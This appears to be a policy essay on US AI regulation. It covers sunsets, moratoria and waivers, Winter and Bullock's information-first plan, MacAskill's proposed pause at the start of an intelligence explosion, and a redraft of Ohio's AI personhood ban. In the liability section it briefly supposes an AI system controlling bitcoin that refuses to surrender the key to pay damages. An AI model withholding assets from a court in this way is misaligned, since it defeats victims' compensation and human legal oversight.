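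Colorado instead delayed the start of its 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems. In August 2025, the legislature moved the date from February 2026 to the end of June 2026. This gave the law's opponents another regular legislative session to seek changes before anyone had to comply. A postponement works like a temporary exemption, so extending one deserves the same scrutiny as renewing an exemption.

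### Blocks and waivers in Congress

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI. Its sponsors later shortened it to five years and exempted some general laws. It would have applied only to states that accepted certain federal broadband money. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

The expiry date made the moratorium better than a permanent block, but it did not solve the main problem, which was the lack of federal rules to replace the state ones. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would have been unlikely to lift the block early or fill the gap. They argue that Congress should decide how to regulate a subject before it overrides the state laws that conflict with its decision, as they say the United States has always done with new technologies.

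A drafter could write that order into the law by making the block last only while an equivalent federal rule is in force. An Illinois bill takes a similar approach at the state level, letting a developer comply by following a designated federal standard that is at least roughly as strict on incident reports and audits. If the federal standard no longer meets those conditions, the state agency must update its guidance. The bill also stops Illinois cities from regulating frontier models. Little oversight is lost, because few cities have staff who could provide it.

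Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules. Such a regulatory sandbox is meant to let companies test products under supervision. Each waiver would expire, as the rule of thumb recommends, but companies could renew it for up to ten years in total, so the expiry dates would matter only if renewal depended on evidence. Before renewal, a company should have to publicly report any injuries and complaints from the first two years, and people whose protections the waiver would suspend should have a chance to reply.

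### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, both of the Institute for Law & AI, have a broader plan for deciding which controls to adopt now and which to postpone. They call it radical optionality, and it rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will transform society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what abilities, benefits and risks such systems will have, or how best to govern them.
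- Because the technology will have both civilian and military uses, governments will eventually have to oversee it.
- Governments need years to build the capacity to do this well, so they cannot wait until such systems exist.

The plan's first priority is information. Developers would publish what they can safely disclose and report more sensitive details to a government office. Independent auditors would check whether companies had adequate safety plans and followed them. Employees could report serious dangers without losing their jobs, even if no one had broken a law. SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves catastrophic risk, so Winter and Bullock want a wider federal law.

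The second priority is the state's ability to act. Governments would hire technical experts, test models themselves and help companies protect their weights from theft. They would also let agencies update definitions, and could write rules that apply only once a stated condition is met. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost any amount on this. They argue that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted would be worth its cost for a small chance of improving the transition. There should be a limit to this argument, because it could justify nearly any project that might help, and experts hired for one project cannot work on another.

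They would postpone licensing systems that require companies to prove a model safe before building it, and they oppose bans on AI research. They also leave out wider emergency powers, which a president could use to stop a dangerous model but also to punish a company for political reasons. Because emergency powers permit government to act, any that a legislature does grant should expire quickly.

Critics can object that this plan suits the industry. Winter and Bullock report that AI companies did not oppose the basic idea of an earlier federal reporting rule, and that some have asked for audits. They estimate that the rule would have made about five companies send one email every few months. They also acknowledge that state transparency laws mostly require documents like the ones companies already publish voluntarily. Meanwhile, developers could keep building and would have more money to fight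 stricter rules later.

Measures that industry supports can still be useful, since information that is easy for a company to supply can be valuable to a regulator. But industry support is a reason for legislators to check whether the information could lead to action. A report that reveals a serious danger is of little use if no agency has the power to respond. Audits like those in Illinois are more demanding than a duty to publish a safety plan, because an outsider can find that the company broke its own rules.

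The plan also depends on governments acting when the time comes, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose advanced AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a loss of 100 if nobody restricts it. A licensing system adopted now would reduce the value of innovation by 5 whether or not the danger was real. It would prevent only half the loss, because nobody yet knows how to design it well. Its expected net gain would be 0.2 × 50 − 5, or 5.

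A later system based on better information might prevent 80 of the loss at the same cost, and the government would adopt it only if the danger proved real. If clear evidence has a 60 percent chance of arriving in time, the gain from waiting is 0.2 × 0.6 × (80 − 5), or 9, multiplied by the chance that the government then acts. Waiting is better than licensing now only if that chance is above about 56 percent. With poorer information, the chance of timely evidence might be 30 percent. Waiting would then gain at most 4.5, and licensing now would be better even if the government were certain to act later.

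The calculation leaves out the cost of gathering information, and the figures for both kinds of licensing are guesses. But it supports Winter and Bullock's view that governments that postpone restrictions must invest heavily in information. It also shows why that investment is not enough. Presidents and Congress have not acted on repeated warnings about Medicare's funding, and governments might not act on a clear warning about AI either.

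Winter and Bullock answer that much stricter measures, such as a treaty against frontier AI development, have no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so people who want them should support the lighter measures in the meantime. Bullock (2026), a shorter account of the plan, accepts that it does not go far enough for those people but argues that they should prefer it to the present situation. This argument is convincing if the lighter law makes a stricter one easier to pass, but less so if legislators treat the lighter law as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

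One reader of Bullock's article replied that deciding when to use the option is the harder problem. Another warned that the US Supreme Court had just made it easier for presidents to dismiss the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission, which could make an expert agency harder to build. Both comments support writing some decisions into law before the people who must make them are under pressure.

### A pause agreed in advance

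William MacAskill proposes a commitment of this kind in a note published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks AI may soon make technology, including AI itself, advance much faster than before, which he calls an intelligence explosion. Under his plan, the United States would promise now to pause frontier AI development for one month when this begins, and would hold an international convention during the pause. He presents the plan as work in progress.

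A panel of experts would make the final decision on the starting point, using technical tests, investment figures and economic data. The panel should act before AI poses a serious risk of taking control from humans and before one country becomes far more powerful than the rest. It should also wait until political leaders can see what is coming and AI systems can help them think it through. These conditions may leave little time to act, or none if leaders recognise the danger late.

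Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own development. The convention would draft treaties on matters such as further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital beings. The United States would probably still make the final decisions, which MacAskill accepts because he thinks a more equal arrangement would be much harder to achieve.

| Question | Radical optionality | MacAskill's pause |
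|---|---|---|
| What happens now? | Governments gather information and build expertise | The United States commits to a future pause |
| What leads to stricter action? | Legislators or agencies decide that they need it | A panel finds that the threshold has been crossed |
| What happens if nobody agrees on new rules? | Existing rules continue | Development resumes after a month unless the pause is extended |

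The main advantage of MacAskill's plan is that it turns a gradual change into a clear event. Politicians can easily put off responding to a trend, but they would have to respond to a pause on a specific date. Think tanks would also have a reason to draft treaties beforehand. The plan depends on radical optionality, since a panel could not judge the threshold well without reliable information from developers.

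A leading country may still refuse to pause. MacAskill replies that a pause would reduce the risk that rivals steal its models or attack first, and that its leaders may themselves fear the coming changes. He also expects the leader to be more than a month ahead. If it is only a few weeks ahead, it could lose its lead during a month's pause, which would give it a strong reason to break its promise. A promise written into statute would be harder to break than one made in a presidential announcement, though Congress could still repeal the statute.

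The convention might also begin too late if AI advanced from the threshold to overwhelming power within weeks. MacAskill thinks this is very unlikely and suggests starting the pause immediately if countries can agree on it in advance. A reader worried instead that officials might declare an intelligence explosion because AI had passed some test, even though progress was not speeding up. The expert panel offers some protection against that, and a mistaken pause would last only a month.

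One month is very little time for diplomacy. Congress has already used more than half of a nine-month extension of surveillance powers without reaching agreement. MacAskill expects negotiators to do most of the drafting beforehand, and says they could extend the pause if they needed longer. But if an extension requires everyone's consent, a country that wants no restrictions can wait for the month to end.

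The default should therefore give countries less to gain from delay. The United States could commit in advance to interim rules, such as independent tests before each larger training run, that would apply after the pause until a treaty replaced them. Developers could then resume their work, but no country could escape all restrictions just by refusing to negotiate.

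## A worked redraft of an AI personhood ban

Ohio's House Bill 469 combines a declaration about sentience, a ban on AI personhood and rules about who pays for harm, so a redraft has to treat each differently. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last in November 2025, and the bill will probably lapse when the session ends in December. The draft below illustrates what a successor passed in 2027 could look like. Ohio's legislative lawyers would still have to check it against the rest of state law.

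The sponsor mainly wants to outlaw "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The case for banning that defence doesn't depend on whether an AI system can feel or on who counts as a person, so the redraft makes that ban permanent and puts an end date only on the denial of personhood.

### The permanent liability rule

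> Section 1. (A) A defendant who developed, supplied, owned or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm on its own or is itself to blame.
>
> (B) AI software is a product under this state's product liability law.
>
> (C) If nobody can identify a person responsible for an AI system, a court may compensate a victim from assets the system controls.
>
> (D) This section does not expire and applies whatever an AI system's legal status.

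The model for (A) is California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which contains nothing about sentience or personhood. Defendants can still dispute whether the AI system caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it. The rule took effect in January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it narrow but targeted. A permanent rule needs to last as AI changes, and in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell predicts that this one "will hold up as the technology continues to evolve".

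Ohio's bill goes further by making the user or owner responsible for any harm, even from misuse (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*), but it does not tell a court how to choose between them. California's rule only removes a defence, so the victim must still prove negligence or a defect. To help victims do this, the redraft keeps the Ohio bill's duties to oversee AI systems and report serious incidents, also without an expiry date.

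Clause (B) settles a disagreement between two witnesses. TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, argued that product liability law already covers defective design. Cory Scott, who runs a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, replied that it generally doesn't cover software, because software isn't tangible property. If Scott is right, the bill's own clause on defective AI systems may achieve very little. He also wants an exemption for open-source developers, who might not be able to bear the cost. Legislators should keep any exemption narrow, since it would leave some victims with nobody to sue.

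The blog post *Ohio House Bill 469* gives the reason for (C). Suppose an AI system whose developer is dead or anonymous injures someone and offers to pay from several million dollars of bitcoin it controls. Ohio's bill voids any attempt to hold an AI system liable, so a court could not order the payment. Courts can already proceed against a ship without treating it as a person, and (C) extends that idea. (C) would help much less if the system refused to give up the key to its bitcoin.

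The bill's definition of AI is also too broad. Scott pointed out that it covers spellcheck and satellite navigation. Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, ask whether a patient with an AI-driven brain implant could still legally marry. The redraft would use California's definition, which covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, and add that no device in a human body affects that human being's legal status. The sponsor, Representative Claggett, has said he intends to tighten the definition, so this change should be easy to agree on.

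### A neutral statement and a temporary ban

> Section 2. This chapter takes no position on whether any AI system is, or could become, sentient or conscious. No court or agency may treat this chapter as evidence on that question.

This neutral statement replaces the declaration that AI systems are non-sentient. Alexander and Simon observe that the law stops people from marrying animals without denying that animals have feelings, and every practical rule in Ohio's bill can likewise work without denying that AI systems are sentient. The neutral statement also avoids an argument over terms. Scott wanted the bill to refer to consciousness instead of sentience, because animals are sentient too, but legislators don't have to choose between the terms if they take no position on either.

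> Section 3. (A) Until 30 September 2033, no court or agency of this state may recognise an AI system as a legal person. During that time an AI system may not marry, own property or direct a company formed in Ohio.
>
> (B) A law against mistreating AI systems does not make them legal persons.

Section 3 restrains courts and agencies but not the legislature, so it avoids the dispute over whether Utah's ban binds later legislatures. Limiting the rule on directors to Ohio companies answers another question from the blog post, whether Ohio courts would have to ignore a contract that an AI director signed for a Michigan company. Clause (B) rules out the broad reading that the Nonhuman Rights Project gives Utah's law.

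The end date is about six years away. Rost, in The Regulatory Review, suggested ten years for Oklahoma's bill. The right length depends on how fast useful evidence is likely to arrive. The earlier formula gives a rough comparison of term lengths, with the harm from an accidental lapse set at 5 and the burden of each renewal raised from 1 to 2 to allow for a proper review. Dividing the net gain by the length of the term gives the average gain per year.

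| Chance of decisive evidence each year | Net gain per year, six-year term | Net gain per year, ten-year term |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 15% | 0.93 | 0.79 |

A ten-year term is therefore better if evidence comes slowly, and a six-year term is better if it comes quickly. Rapid progress in AI doesn't guarantee rapid progress in understanding consciousness, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* predicts that experts will remain divided for some time. But if AI progresses quickly, by 2037 the ban would apply to systems very unlike those its drafters had in mind. A six-year term also limits the harm a mistaken law can do before it expires. A legislature that insisted on ten years could still accept the rest of the draft, since an early review would make up for part of the delay.

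### What happens at the end of the term

> Section 4. (A) When section 3 expires, courts shall decide who is a person under the rest of Ohio law.
>
> (B) Expiry does not by itself give an AI system any right or legal status, and it implies no finding about sentience.
>
> (C) Section 1.58 of the Revised Code applies to the expiry as if it were a repeal.

Section 1.59 of the Ohio Revised Code defines "person" to include individuals, corporations, trusts, partnerships and associations, and does not mention AI. A court could in theory read "person" to include AI after the ban lapsed, as it could today. Sponsors might ask for a rule that only the legislature can recognise an AI system as a person, but that would in effect continue the ban.

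Clause (C) is included because the Ohio Revised Code's *1.58 Reenactment, amendment, or repeal of statute* protects existing rights and pending cases when legislators re-enact, amend or repeal a law, but expiry does not appear in its title or opening words. The redraft also leaves the general definition of "person" unchanged. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1.57*, repealing a law that repealed an earlier one does not revive the earlier one. If a drafter replaced the general definition for six years, courts might face a similar question about whether the old wording returned when the replacement expired.

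> Section 5. (A) By 30 September 2031, the Auditor of State shall publish a report by independent experts who disagree about AI sentience. The experts shall answer these questions:
>
> (1) Is there a realistic possibility that an AI system now in use can feel?
>
> (2) Has a court or agency relied on section 3 to refuse a claim or a protection?
>
> (3) Would ending section 3 make it harder for injured people to recover damages?
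>
> (B) The Auditor shall obtain a short assessment of question (1) by 30 September 2029.

A report due two years before expiry gives the public time to test it and lets a newly elected House vote on it. Ohio's constitution limits appropriations to two years, so legislators can't set aside money for the report in 2027. It therefore matters that the auditor has a budget for other work. The experts answer only factual questions and leave the moral ones to legislators.

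> Section 6. If the assessment under section 5(B), or a study by the National Academies, finds a realistic possibility that an AI system now in use can feel, the auditor shall publish an additional report within one year.

This is a narrower version of Rost's trigger, and the 2029 assessment ensures that someone looks at the evidence. A positive finding leads only to a report and a vote, because the finding could easily be wrong.

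> Section 7. (A) Each house shall vote on a bill to repeal section 3 within six months of a report under section 6.
>
> (B) Each house shall vote between 1 March and 31 May 2033 on a bill to renew section 3 for up to six years.
>
> (C) Each bill shall deal with nothing else. Members may amend it, and any member may bring it to a vote if no committee has done so.

The opening date gives members elected in November 2032 time to read the report. The closing date allows for the ninety days most Ohio laws must wait before taking effect, so a renewal passed in May can be in force by the end of September. The right to amend has a precedent in the Ohio General Assembly's rules for reviewing state agencies, which define renewal as continuing an agency, possibly with changes.

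> Section 8. If no renewal has become law by 30 September 2033, section 3 continues until 31 March 2034, unless either house has rejected renewal or the governor has vetoed it. This extension can happen only once.

The extension mainly reassures supporters of the ban that they won't lose it because of a crowded calendar.

### Five designs in four futures

The four alternatives to the redraft are Ohio's bill as introduced and three versions that each add one provision to its text: a ten-year expiry date for the whole bill, a periodic review, or a power for a state agency to exempt particular kinds of AI system from the declaration and the ban.

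| Design | Strong evidence of sentience | Strong evidence against it | No progress | Deadlocked legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ban | Law stays wrong until a repeal bill passes | Law happens to be right, at no extra cost | Ban continues unexamined | Ban continues |
| Ban with a sunset | Legislators can wait until year ten, then must renew or let it lapse | Legislators must still renew a sound law | Politics decides the renewal | Whole bill lapses, including the liability rules |
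| Ban with a review only | Report recommends change, which legislators can ignore | Report confirms the law | Reports repeat one another | Ban continues |
| Ban with delegated power | Agency can exempt the systems within months, if it chooses | Agency leaves the law alone | Agency has little reason to act but may face pressure | Agency decides alone |
| Redraft | Vote follows within about eighteen months of a formal finding | Renewal should be easy, but the review costs money | Members vote on their moral views | Ban lapses after six months at most, and liability rules remain |

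Someone can exploit each design. Under the original ban and the review-only version, the law's supporters can ignore all new evidence and focus on blocking one repeal bill. A sunset on the whole bill would let companies end its liability rules by delaying renewal.

Under delegation, a company could lobby the agency to exempt its AI system from the ban on personhood and then argue that accident victims should sue the system instead of the company. The permanent liability rule would defeat that argument even if Ohio later recognised some AI systems as persons, so a legislature that prefers delegation should still adopt Section 1.

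The redraft's weak point is the choice of experts. The auditor is an elected politician and could pick a panel whose answer was predictable. Requiring experts who disagree makes this harder, and publishing their reasons would expose a poor choice, but neither removes the risk. Supporters of the ban could also gain six months by preventing a vote. A governor who opposed the ban could end it by vetoing the renewal bill, unless three fifths of each house voted to override.

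Such a conflict is easy to imagine. *Republicans in Ohio Senate send controversial abortion-related bills to DeWine* (Ingles, 2026) reports that Republican lawmakers were pushing to pass those bills before a new Democratic governor takes over. The parties may divide differently over AI, since Kentucky's proposed ban has a Democratic sponsor. Under the redraft, a deadlock would do little harm in any case, because people injured by AI systems keep their claims.

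If strong evidence showed that AI systems cannot feel, the original ban would have been the cheapest choice. A legislator who is nearly certain of that has little reason to fund reviews. The redraft is for legislators who are less sure, or who need the votes of less certain colleagues.

### What opponents of the redraft could say

Courts and businesses want to know what the law will be. TechNet told Ohio legislators that the bill's liability rules would increase uncertainty, and a Missouri Chamber of Commerce representative, quoted in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, complained that a similar bill there was unclear and would deter investment. Both bills were permanent, so permanence doesn't guarantee certainty. The redraft keeps the rules that insurers and companies price into their contracts and reopens only the question of personhood in 2033. Anyone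 hoping to build a business around AI systems that own property would still face some uncertainty, but the original ban would forbid that business altogether.

A sponsor may see the end date as a concession, and for Claggett it would be a large one. He told reporters that his bill is meant to define "what will forever and always be non-sentient", and he would have to give that up to accept Section 2. The best offer to him is to make his liability rule permanent and let a simple majority renew the ban. If he will accept only one change, dropping the declaration matters more than adding the end date.

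The hardest objection is that Ohio could keep more options open by passing no ban at all, which follows from the case AI Frontiers makes for waiting. Judges are unlikely to extend personhood to AI before legislators do, since *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* cites a 2021 survey of court decisions that found little support for expanding legal personhood. Legislators could also renew even a temporary ban every six years out of habit. Defenders of the redraft can reply that without a statute nobody has to study the question or vote on it. They can also cite *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, which argues that if an AI person did emerge, the legal system would need a procedure for recognising it, and an expert report could help legislators design one.

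That reply supports commissioning a study, which Ohio could do without banning anything. A legislature that is free to choose should therefore pass Section 1 and the review without the ban. The full redraft makes most sense as an amendment when a permanent ban already has the votes to pass.
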